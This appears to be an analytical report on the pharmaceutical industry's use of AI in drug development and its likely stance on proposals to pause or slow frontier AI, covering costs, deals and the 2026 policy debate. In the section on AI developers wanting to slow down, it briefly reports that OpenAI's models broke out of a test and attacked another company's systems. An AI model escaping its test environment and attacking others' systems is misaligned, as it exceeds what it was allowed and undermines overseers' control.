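# The pharmaceutical industry's stakes in frontier AI and its likely position on AI pauses

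## How medicines are developed, where AI is used, and what an AI pause would stop

The pharmaceutical industry now uses artificial intelligence (AI) at many points in developing, testing and selling medicines. Some of its AI models are specialised and predict one kind of thing, such as the shape of a protein. The rest are general-purpose models that drug companies rent from developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Campaigners and some politicians want an AI pause, which would halt or slow the development of more capable AI by law or agreement. No large drug company or pharmaceutical trade association appears to have said publicly whether it would support one, so the industry's likely position can only be inferred from its interests, contracts and past political conduct.

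Drug companies' position on a pause matters because medical benefit is a leading argument against pausing. During a public debate on AI safety in September 2026, advocates of AI argued that slowing frontier AI would delay life-saving medicines (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Axios). Drug companies can check that claim in a way that AI developers mostly cannot, because they know which of their own programmes used AI, how much time it saved and whether the drugs then worked in patients. If a large drug company testified that a pause would do it little harm, the argument would be much weaker. Such testimony would be credible even though drug companies have a financial interest in AI.

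### From target to approved medicine

The development of a hypothetical pill for a chronic inflammatory disease begins when biologists find evidence that an overactive enzyme helps drive the disease. The enzyme is then the pill's target. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* uses this term for any molecule, such as a protein or a stretch of DNA, with an important role in how a disease starts or progresses.

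Chemists next look for a molecule that binds to the enzyme and blocks it. Many molecules will bind, but few could be medicines, because a medicine must also reach the inflamed tissue in a sufficient amount, leave other enzymes alone and do no serious harm. Databases list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market, according to *AI in Drug R&D*, an essay by an industry veteran (Shaywitz, 2026). The molecule the company picks for development is called the candidate. This discovery stage takes about six years, according to *The Scientist*.

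Preclinical research follows, with laboratory and animal tests that "answer basic questions about safety", according to *The Drug Development Process*, a guide from the FDA, the US medicines regulator. If the pill passes, the company tests it in people. In Phase I, the company usually gives different doses to a small group of healthy volunteers to see whether the pill is safe. In Phase II, it gives the pill to patients with the disease and looks for signs that the pill acts as intended. In Phase III, it enrols many more patients to establish whether the pill works, and the smaller the expected benefit over a placebo, the more patients it needs. The regulator then reviews the data, which takes another six to twelve months.

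Most drug candidates fail. The success rates in the table come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a paper from the data company Citeline. The average spending figures come from *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a report by the US Congressional Budget Office.

| Stage | Programmes that pass, 2014–23 (Chancellor) | Average spending per drug (CBO) |
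|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | $28 million |
| Phase II | 28.0% | $65 million |
| Phase III | 55.0% | $282 million |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | not given |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 6.7% chance that a drug entering phase I will reach the market. CBO gives a higher figure from an older sample. Of 100 drugs that entered trials, about 60 reached phase II, just over 20 reached phase III and about 12 won approval. Part of the difference is probably that Chancellor counts every pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that succeeds against one cancer and fails against three others adds three failures. Success rates have also fallen, from 10.4% in the 2014 edition of the same series. In both sources, phase II, where a drug first has to show an effect in patients, has the lowest success rate.

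Developing a medicine takes a decade or more, though sources disagree on how much of that time trials take. CBO cites averages of 31 months for preclinical work and 95 months for trials, about ten and a half years in total. PhRMA (2021), the main lobby of large drug companies in the United States, gives at least ten years from discovery to market, with six or seven of them in trials. Trials seem to have slowed since then. Clinical development alone took a median of ten years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug companies. IQVIA lists slow patient enrolment, long trials and idle time between trials as the causes.

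Costs are harder to estimate, because studies differ in what they include and whose accounts they use. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct research spending was $150 million per drug. Adding the cost of capital, meaning the return that the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere, raised the median to $193 million, and adding the cost of failed drugs raised it to $708 million. A few very expensive drugs pulled the mean up to $1.31 billion. Another independent study, *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated a mean of $879 million, also including failures and the cost of capital.

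PhRMA puts the cost of developing a medicine at $2.6 billion per drug. It has an interest in a high figure, because the industry argues that lower drug prices would devastate research. The best-known estimate of about that size relies on confidential figures that companies reported about themselves, and Mulcahy and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot validate them. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams, 2025) explains that the Congressional Budget Office has replaced this kind of survey data in its forecasting model with costs from public financial reports. Still, $2.6 billion may be about right for the largest firms. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consultancy Deloitte, puts their average at $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010.

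Delay raises costs in all these calculations. Adams's model uses a cost of capital of 8.6% a year, so a dollar spent ten years before launch counts as about $2.28 at launch. In the same model, a company enters phase III only if the chance of success multiplied by the expected revenue exceeds the cost of the trial. A company can therefore gain from an AI system that saves time or raises a drug's chance of success.

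### Where AI enters the process

So far AI has helped most in the early stages of drug development. According to Shaywitz, this is because these methods do well where researchers have plenty of relevant data, can state precisely what they want and get quick, cheap and reliable feedback. Predicting a protein's shape meets these conditions unusually well, because decades of laboratory work had supplied correct answers to learn from. Designing a molecule for a known target meets them fairly well. Choosing the right target and predicting whether patients will benefit are much harder, because the answer may come only after a trial lasting years, and more computing power can't speed up a slow disease.

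Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small drug companies' AI programmes also used AI most often to design a molecule, usually against a known target, and less often to find a new target. In the latest three-year window, 75% of these programmes passed phase I, a much higher share than for similar programmes without AI, but they did no better in phase II. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if AI produces better molecules but does not yet pick better targets.

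That leaves the most valuable problem, failure in trials, largely untouched. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a journal article that Shaywitz co-wrote, compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process and found that better odds in trials, especially around phase II, would help most. It called the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Around mid-2026, no AI-discovered drug had completed trials and reached patients, according to Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*. But this record is weaker evidence about current AI than it looks, because a drug now in phase II was designed years ago and its result reflects the software of that time.

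AI also has uses in running trials. Shaywitz expects it to help find patients, choose hospitals, draft documents for regulators and manage data. Much of this is reading, writing and office work, which suits a general-purpose model better than a specialised one. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that such uses would be superficial, because the big expense is enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

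### Predictive tools and general agents

A predictive tool is a specialised model that answers one kind of scientific question and takes no actions. A general agent is a general-purpose model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software or laboratory equipment.

Suppose the chemists working on the inflammation pill have designed 2,000 molecules and can afford to make twenty. One worry is that some of the molecules may block hERG, a channel in heart cells, which can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. A chemist can enter each molecule's structure into a predictive tool, and a model trained on past measurements estimates how likely the molecule is to block the channel. The chemist still has to weigh the 2,000 estimates against everything else the team knows, choose the twenty and order the ingredients.

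With a general agent, the chemist instead types a request for twenty molecules that should block the enzyme, are unlikely to harm the heart and can be made within a month. The agent searches the literature on the enzyme, writes code to filter the list, looks up ingredients in suppliers' catalogues and drafts an order. If the company has connected it to laboratory robots, it can start the synthesis and use the results to choose the next batch. The same model could also draft a trial protocol.

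In practice the agent would get its estimate of the heart risk by sending the structures to the hERG model, rather than relying on its general reading. It might also call a structure predictor such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for working out a protein's three-dimensional shape, to see where on the enzyme a molecule could bind. Companies combine the two because the predictor gives fast, inexpensive answers with an error rate that chemists can measure, while the agent chooses which predictions to run and how to use the results. If a law restricted agents but spared predictive tools, the chemists would keep the predictions but go back to doing the steps in between by hand.

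### What people mean by a pause

The word "pause" covers measures that would affect a drug company in very different ways. PauseAI (2024), a proposal from the campaign group of the same name, includes versions of several.

The proposal's central demand is a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed. The halt covers any such system whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a count known as training compute), that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or whose capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's. A halt to training alone would leave existing models in use, so a drug company could keep renting its current model but would not get the next one. The proposal also says it does not target narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

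A limit on deploying agents would let AI developers continue to train models, but their customers could not let those models carry out tasks on their own, or could do so only with permission. Depending on its wording, it could take away something a drug company already relies on. PauseAI asks for official approval before models are deployed and does not single out agents.

Governments could also limit chips or data centres. PauseAI treats this as a long-term measure and suggests restricting advances in chip design and manufacturing, in case dangerous training runs become cheap enough for anyone to afford. Existing models would stay legal and keep running on existing machines, but computing would become scarcer and more expensive as demand grew. This would also affect predictive tools, because protein-structure models run on the same kinds of chip as chatbots. Of these measures, a chip limit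 is the hardest to combine with a carve-out, an exemption for a named class of systems, uses or users, because someone would have to check what the chips are computing, whereas a training rule can exempt biology models by name.

### Who makes up the industry

Large drug companies sell medicines worldwide and prefer to fund research from those sales. Biotechs are small research firms, many without a product on the market, that depend on venture capital and on deals with larger companies. According to CBO figures from around 2019, companies with annual revenues below $500 million accounted for more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase III, while those with revenues of $1 billion or more had started only about 20%. The large companies often buy what the small ones invent, and over three decades about a fifth of drugs in development changed hands through an acquisition. The large firms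 also do most of the testing. Among the 268 listed companies that Mulcahy and colleagues examined, twenty ran 81% of trial activity in 2019, measured by the number of patients and the months they spent in trials.

AI-first drug firms, such as Recursion and Insilico Medicine, have built their research around AI from the start. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI-based drug development this decade, according to PitchBook data cited by Primack and Rychlewski. A pause could hurt these firms even if it did not apply to any model they own, because they raise money on the promise of AI and a new legal risk might deter investors. A biotech with a dozen scientists has a different worry, because it may rent an AI agent to do work it cannot afford to hire people for. A large company can more easily wait out a pause or build its own models.

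The trade associations reflect these divisions imperfectly. The World Economic Forum's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA)* describes PhRMA as representing the leading research-based drug companies in the United States. Members must spend at least $200 million a year and at least 10% of their sales on research, according to the membership rule published by IPWatchdog, a patent law website. That excludes most biotechs. The average listed company outside the top twenty spent about $140 million on research in 2019, based on figures from Mulcahy and colleagues. The biotechs' main US association is BIO, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. In Europe, EFPIA, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, covers a wider range of companies. It says its members include 36 national associations, 40 leading companies and a growing number of smaller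 firms. A PhRMA statement on AI would therefore be better evidence of what large companies want than of what biotechs want.

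## Three positions the industry could take, and the case for each

If governments moved to pause frontier AI, the pharmaceutical industry could support the pause in exchange for an exemption for its predictive tools. It could oppose any restriction, alongside those who say a pause would delay cures. Or it could stay out of the argument, save its influence for fights over drug prices, and ask for an exemption only if a bill threatened its own tools. The first and third positions may both end in a request for an exemption, but only in the first would drug companies also support the limits on everyone else's general-purpose AI.

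### What drug companies have said

The industry appears to have said nothing about a pause from July to early December 2026, although AI executives and members of Congress argued about slowing AI throughout those months. This is less certain for PhRMA, BIO and EFPIA than for the companies, because associations often state their views in letters and consultation responses that the press does not cover.

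The closest thing to a statement came from Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in a video that AI would cure cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in less than ten years. The video was tied to Anthropic's sale of shares, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Ricks replied on X that the vision was appealing but unlikely to come true. According to *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, his reasons were that large gaps remain in our knowledge of biology and that randomised human trials are still the main bottleneck. He was excited about AI in medicine but expected steady, gradual progress.

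Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review: "This isn't solved in a day by AI" (article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials, and Boshoff said AI was already helping, though gradually.

Neither man mentioned a pause. Their view weakens the claim that slowing frontier AI would soon lead to many deaths, because if trials are what limits how fast medicines arrive, a year's delay in AI would probably delay most medicines by much less than a year. But both have a commercial reason to play down Amodei's forecast. Anthropic has been hiring biologists and buying biotechs, and an investor who believed Amodei might expect less of a future for Lilly or Pfizer. An executive can also doubt that AI will end cancer within ten years and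 still not want to give up the gradual gains from the next model.

### AI developers now want to slow down

Until the summer of 2026, a drug company that sided with AI developers would have been opposing a slowdown. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to.

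The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could do the same on a far larger scale. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

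None of this is support for a pause. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also proposes legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed some of its own training. Altman, too, has said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, although OpenAI has written in a policy post about deciding when development should "slow or stop".

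Other technology companies have objections even to pacing. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to ensure the safety of its own models. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "we don't need any new laws". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

The White House also resists new limits. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But his administration restricted several frontier models in the two months before the July statement, and Anthropic had to suspend two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls.

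A drug company that wants to support AI developers therefore has to decide which ones. It can join Anthropic and OpenAI in accepting a slowdown or Meta and Nvidia in opposing one, but backing a full pause would put it at odds with both groups. A slowdown would be the easiest of the three positions to endorse, because the company would keep the models it rents now and still get better ones, only later.

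### Medical benefit as an argument for both sides

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs". Defending the bill, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he, too, was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

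Casar and ITIF agree that AI can help medicine but disagree about whether that help depends on systems more capable than today's. In its statement, ITIF names no drug or research programme that needs such systems. The most notable late-stage use that Primack and Rychlewski found was a phase III trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each cancer patient's tumour. This is a specific prediction task, closer to the work of a predictive tool than of a general agent.

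The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument in August, before the bill existed. Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause, partly because a Stanford University team had used AI to create new viruses. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, replied that the viruses attack bacteria, including bacteria that have become resistant to a natural virus, so they might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Londoño argued that pausing AI would stop such breakthroughs, but doesn't show that the Stanford work needed a frontier general-purpose model. A pause that exempted specialised biology models might not have affected it. Sanders saw a weapon in the same experiment that Londoño saw as a treatment, and drug companies would face similar disagreements about their research in any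 debate about a pause.

Amodei's position is awkward for people who oppose a slowdown on medical grounds. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so by his own estimate a slowdown would do great harm. He wants one anyway, because he thinks that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

A narrow pause, one that stopped only the work that helps AI improve itself, might even speed up biology. AI developers now put much of their computing power, data and staff into coding and automated AI research. Under a narrow pause, they could still sell AI for everything else, and they might spend more on science to replace the growth they had lost. A model's skills depend heavily on its training material, so a model trained mainly for biology could keep improving even under a cap on training compute.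 But regulators would struggle to tell permitted training from forbidden training. Many investors have also backed AI developers in the hope of very general systems, and if they withdrew their money, biology could end up with less funding.

### The case for backing a carve-out

A pause on general models would not affect a large drug company's own predictive tools or its decades of laboratory results. Those results include unpublished failed experiments that an AI developer cannot find on the internet. If general models stopped improving, the company's private data would keep their value for longer.

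Some investors also think the field mainly lacks data. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that it needs more data for models of biology and a faster regulatory system. He expects AI to disrupt the industry once it has the data, along with quantum computing eventually, but he did not mention better general-purpose models. A company that shared his view could give up the next few frontier models without minding much.

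Drug companies are also used to the kind of control that the Sanders-Casar bill would create, because they already need a regulator's approval for every medicine. Under the bill, AI developers would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Casar said that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". Pharmaceuticals are about the best example he could give, and an executive who told Congress that companies can innovate under such rules would be a valuable witness for him.

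A pause could also hold back Anthropic, a competitor whose move into medicine depends on its general models. But it would protect drugmakers from only some competitors. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spinout, raised $5 billion in November, according to Newsroom America's summary, and its methods grew out of AlphaFold. An exemption for predictive tools would probably protect Isomorphic as well as Pfizer.

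A weakness of this forecast is that a drug company would have little reason to support the rest of the bill once lawmakers had exempted its tools. It would then gain from the pause only if the pause slowed its rivals or made the world safer, and everyone else would share the added safety whether or not they had lobbied for it. Supporting the bill might also anger the AI developers whose models the company rents. A company that fears AI competition more than it needs AI suppliers might accept that risk. Others would probably take the exemption and say nothing about the pause.

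### The case for resisting any restriction

An exemption for predictive tools may not help drug companies much, because they already use general-purpose AI so widely. Boshoff says that Pfizer uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. Predictive tools such as protein-structure models can't do that work. If a law limited what general models could do for customers, Pfizer would have to hire people for these jobs or do them more slowly. Even if a law halted only training, a company that had reorganised its trials or laboratories in expectation of better models would have to reconsider those changes.

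The exemption might not last, either. Lawmakers would have to distinguish predictive tools from general agents, which companies already use together, and officials could later interpret the exemption more narrowly. The Sanders-Casar bill would also ban systems that can help design chemical or biological weapons, and a model that warns a chemist about toxic molecules could help someone else look for poisons. The summer's restrictions on frontier models give companies another reason for caution. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anyone who had built work around them lost access for weeks, and Nolan describes the government as acting with few rules and little transparency.

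Drug companies could worry about the precedent a bill would set even if it left all their current tools alone. ITIF objects that a ban would rest "largely on predictions about what AI might become". Governments seldom stop a whole field of research because of where it might lead, and a company that works on gene editing or engineered viruses has good reason not to want Congress to do so more often. ITIF's point about China applies to medicines too, since Chinese biotechs might get the better models if only the United States paused.

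But resistance would be hard to defend in public. Berkowitz describes voters as alarmed about AI, and the companies that build the models now say they should slow down. If a drug lobby told a congressional hearing that a pause would lead to deaths, a sceptical senator could quote Ricks and Boshoff on gradual progress. The industry would do better to argue that a pause would disrupt its operations, which is easier to support but much less moving.

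### The case for staying out

Trade associations have limited time, money and goodwill in Congress, and drug prices affect their members' revenue far more directly than a pause on AI training would. Sanders, who sponsored the pause bill, is also one of the best-known critics of drug prices in Congress. A drug company that endorsed his bill would be helping an opponent, and one that attacked it would give him another reason to go after the industry.

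The bill also has little chance of becoming law soon. Trump opposes outside control of AI and describes its development as a race with China. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable AI deal between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban. A drug company would gain little from using its influence against a bill that is likely to fail anyway, especially when ITIF and Cato are already making the medical argument at no cost to it.

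Silence would also avoid a dispute among drug companies, because AI-first firms and small biotechs might want to fight a bill that large companies could accept. An association that represents all of them would find it easier to say nothing until a bill hurt most of its members.

The industry's silence since July fits this forecast best, but it is weak evidence, because companies that planned to resist or to bargain for an exemption might also stay silent until a bill looked likely to pass.

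If drug companies wait, legislators may settle the important definitions before they get involved. If AI developers and safety groups had already agreed on what counts as an advanced system, drug lobbyists would have to reopen that agreement. Drug companies could get involved earlier by citing Nadella's call for "broad representation" across fields. They could ask to join discussions about standards and explain what their tools do, without saying whether they want a pause.

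### The facts that would decide between them

Drug companies could accept strict limits on general agents if most of the value they get from AI comes from predictive tools. If more of it comes from agents, a carve-out for predictive tools would leave much of that value unprotected. Boshoff's "for everything" doesn't show how much companies depend on further progress in general AI, because a company can use a chatbot in every department and still lose little if the chatbot stops improving.

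A drug company's position also depends on its relationship with AI developers. A company that relies on Anthropic's models wants Anthropic to do well, but it may be less supportive if it expects Anthropic to launch competing medicines. These conflicting interests give it a reason not to take a public position.

The wording of a bill could matter more than all of this. Casar has said he would not pause every AI system, but a drug company can't be sure from that whether a pause would cover its own protein model or the agent it rents. The industry would have little reason to fight a law that only halted new training. If the law also withdrew models that companies already used, or made chips scarce, even a company with no opinion about frontier AI would have to respond.

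How strongly a company responded to a pause would depend on how many months it added to a drug's development and how much revenue the company lost as a result. If the delay and lost revenue were small, even companies that disliked the pause would probably stay out of the debate. Large losses would push them to resist, unless an exemption prevented most of those losses.

Even with good answers to these questions, a company's interests would not fully predict its lobbying. Drug companies might benefit from a carve-out but still refuse to endorse limits on another industry because they had never done so before. Their past lobbying on AI rules and drug prices can show whether they usually fight a bill outright or bargain for exemptions, and how early they start.

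## Which AI does the work in drug companies: predictive tools or general agents

Most of the AI deals that drug companies announce are for predictive tools, but general models probably do more of their everyday work. *The 2026 Pharma R&D AI Sourcing Map* (Ilancheran) sorts 50 deals that drug companies disclosed between 1 January and 14 October 2026. About 64% were for drug discovery and the search for targets, and 24% were for clinical development. The other 12%, or about six deals, were company-wide and included contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, and some cloud and chip suppliers.

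Counting deals understates the role of general models, because a discovery deal may concern a couple of diseases while a company-wide contract can reach every employee. Many purchases are also never announced as deals. Ilancheran found no announced deals aimed directly at manufacturing or at monitoring the side effects of drugs on sale, since companies usually buy tools for this work as ordinary software and services. Comparing what each system takes in, what it produces and who could switch it off is more useful.

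### Predictive tools inside drug companies

Eli Lilly trained TuneLab's models on its own research data and opened them to biotechs in September 2025. A chemist enters the structure of a molecule, and the models estimate properties such as how quickly the body would clear it and whether it might be toxic. Lilly says the training data cost more than $1 billion to gather. Biotechs get access in return for contributing their own data.

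Drug companies don't normally share unpublished results with each other, so TuneLab uses federated learning. Each partner trains a copy of a model on its own data, inside its own systems, and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. A third party combines these changes into a better model that all the partners can use. Lilly and the biotechs never see each other's molecules. TuneLab could keep improving during a pause on frontier models, because it depends on new measurements from partners, not on the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

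In 2025, Pfizer scientists and outside collaborators published FLOWR, a model that designs new molecules. Given the three-dimensional shape of a pocket in a protein, it generates a set of molecules that should fit there. It trains on molecules known to bind to proteins, learning to move randomly scattered atoms step by step into such a molecule, and can then do the same for a new pocket. AstraZeneca has its own molecule designer, REINVENT, and has released the code for anyone to use.

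Lilly, Pfizer and AstraZeneca can run these models for as long as they have the computers. No AI developer can withdraw these models, and a halt to training general models would not affect them.

### Predictive tools from outside suppliers

Drug companies have less control over AI run by outside suppliers, though how much less varies. Isomorphic Labs runs its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, itself. A partner brings a target and gets molecules back, but not the model. Lilly and Novartis have worked with Isomorphic since 2024, and Merck signed a deal in November 2026, the same month Isomorphic raised $5 billion. According to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Isomorphic will spend the money on IsoDDE, on other biology models and on moving its own drugs towards trials. If a law stopped the use of IsoDDE, the partners would keep the molecules they already had but could not design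 more with it.

AstraZeneca has hired insitro, an AI-first drug firm, to find new targets for a severe form of fatty liver disease and for diseases of the heart muscle. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* describes a platform that combines human genetics with laboratory models of disease to predict what drives an illness. AstraZeneca will run any trials. AI has so far improved the choice of targets less than the design of molecules, and AstraZeneca will not know for years whether the deal has worked.

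Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Schrödinger and BMS expand partnership to deploy AI for drug discovery* reports that Bristol Myers Squibb has expanded its partnership with Schrödinger. Schrödinger's software estimates how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, and chemists at drug companies can run it themselves. It combines machine learning with simulations of the physical forces between atoms, and a law about AI might not cover the simulations.

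Boltz, which grew out of research at MIT, publishes its main models as open-source software. Dogum reports that Boltz has partnerships with six of the world's twenty largest drug companies and that use among its paying customers has grown fiftyfold since June. A drug company with a copy of an open model can keep using it even if the supplier closes. It would lose the supplier's support and updates, which matters less to a company with its own computational chemists than to a small biotech.

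### Why headline deal values mislead

The AstraZeneca deal is worth up to $1.5 billion, but AstraZeneca has agreed to pay only $40 million upfront, less than 3% of the total. The other $1.46 billion depends on milestones, which in deals like this are usually events such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales.

By a rough calculation, the expected cost could be about $83 million, or between 5% and 6% of the headline figure. If the whole $1.46 billion fell due when one drug won approval, the expected payment would be about $98 million, because by Chancellor's figures a drug that enters phase I has a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. If the approval came ten years after the deal, discounting at the cost of capital in Adams's model would reduce that to about $43 million in today's money. Adding the $40 million upfront gives $83 million.

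The real terms are bound to differ from this. Some milestones probably fall due earlier, when the odds of reaching them are better, and the partnership might produce more than one drug. But insitro and AstraZeneca still have to find the targets, so no drug from the deal is anywhere near phase I, and payments tied to sales may never fall due even if a drug wins approval.

Ilancheran notes that most of the largest headline values in 2026 depend on milestones in this way. Large contracts for computing and software platforms are an exception, because drug companies commit to them for several years and don't tie them to a single drug. These contracts are therefore better evidence of what a company expects to need.

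Spending on general models is harder to see. Novo Nordisk disclosed no financial terms for its deal with Anthropic, and Ilancheran reports that large drug companies increasingly pay AI suppliers by usage, which leaves no large total to announce. Comparing announced sums therefore overstates the importance of predictive tools, because it can miss a large and rising monthly bill for general models.

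### General models and agents

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery, in April 2026. Anthropic followed on 30 June with Claude Science, a workspace for its general model, Claude. Poltorak (2026) reports in *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help speed up drug* that the workspace combines more than 60 scientific databases and computing tools. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and Claude chooses the tools, runs the analysis and returns the result with a record of its steps. Claude Science also uses Nvidia's BioNeMo, a toolkit for AI in biology, according to pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*.

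Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent did part of a chemist's work. After making a molecule, chemists have to check that it is the right one and that it is pure. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one sample and a short request. Claude worked out the undocumented format of one file, analysed the data within 23 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. Claude also caught an error in its first reading of a follow-up test.

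The laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but much of that time was probably waiting, since a chemist normally needs only half an hour to an hour for the analysis. The agent therefore saves much less work than the four days suggest. It does remove the queue, which helps when a team makes hundreds of molecules, though a laboratory could also shorten the queue by hiring.

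Drug companies have signed up for this kind of help across their whole business. Bristol Myers Squibb's contract with Anthropic covers clinical development, manufacturing, and corporate and commercial work, according to BioSpace. The company wants to use AI to cut drug development time by 30%, and its chief executive said it was well on its way to beating that target, MedCity News (2026) reported. The target covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the company expects from Claude. The company's digital chief, Greg Meyers, says in a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that Claude will make decades of scattered company knowledge available to every employee. Although the testimonial comes from a sales page, it shows that Meyers wants Claude to do a job that no predictive tool could do.

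Novo Nordisk announced its own partnership with Anthropic on 16 September. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reports that the first project will test Claude Science on selected research tasks and that Novo will also use Anthropic's frontier models to write software. Four days earlier, Amodei had called on developers to improve their models more slowly. The companies had presumably been negotiating for some time, but Novo evidently didn't think slower progress was a reason to hold back. It also has a partnership with OpenAI. Having two suppliers protects Novo if one raises prices or loses a model, but not if a law restricts frontier models in general.

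Moderna was an early customer of OpenAI. Within two months of adopting the business version of ChatGPT, its staff had built 750 custom assistants, according to a case study OpenAI published in 2024. One helps the people running a vaccine trial check their choice of dose. Lilly began working with OpenAI in 2024 on drugs against resistant bacteria.

The table lists the main public examples. A dash means the table has no example for that company, though the company may well use such a system.

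| Company | Own predictive models | Predictive tools from suppliers | General models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | TuneLab | Isomorphic, insitro | OpenAI |
| Pfizer | FLOWR | – | Used "for everything", according to Boshoff |
| AstraZeneca | REINVENT | insitro | – |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | – | Schrödinger, insitro | Anthropic |
| Novo Nordisk | – | – | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Moderna | Choice of targets for personal cancer vaccines | – | OpenAI |
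| Enveda (biotech) | PRISM, a discovery platform | – | Anthropic |

A large drug company can usually keep using its own predictive models whatever happens to its suppliers. None of the companies in the table appears to have trained a frontier general model, so they all depend on a handful of developers for that kind of AI. A drug company that rents Claude decides which data to send and keeps the results, but the developer keeps the model, so the company has no copy to use if it loses access.

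### What Anthropic's partners achieved

The most detailed evidence on general models in use comes from Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which describes research partnerships with Bristol Myers Squibb, four biotechs (BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda and Generate Biomedicines) and The Column Group, an investment firm. Anthropic published the results on 27 October, about three weeks before it sold shares to the public, and it had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones. Most of the work has not reached human trials.

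Enveda's test is the easiest to judge. According to Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026), Enveda gave Claude 1,061 pages of manufacturing records for a phase II drug and asked it to flag problems. Four Enveda reviewers and some outside consultants checked the same records. A member of the quality team then judged the findings by whether an auditor would be likely to raise them.

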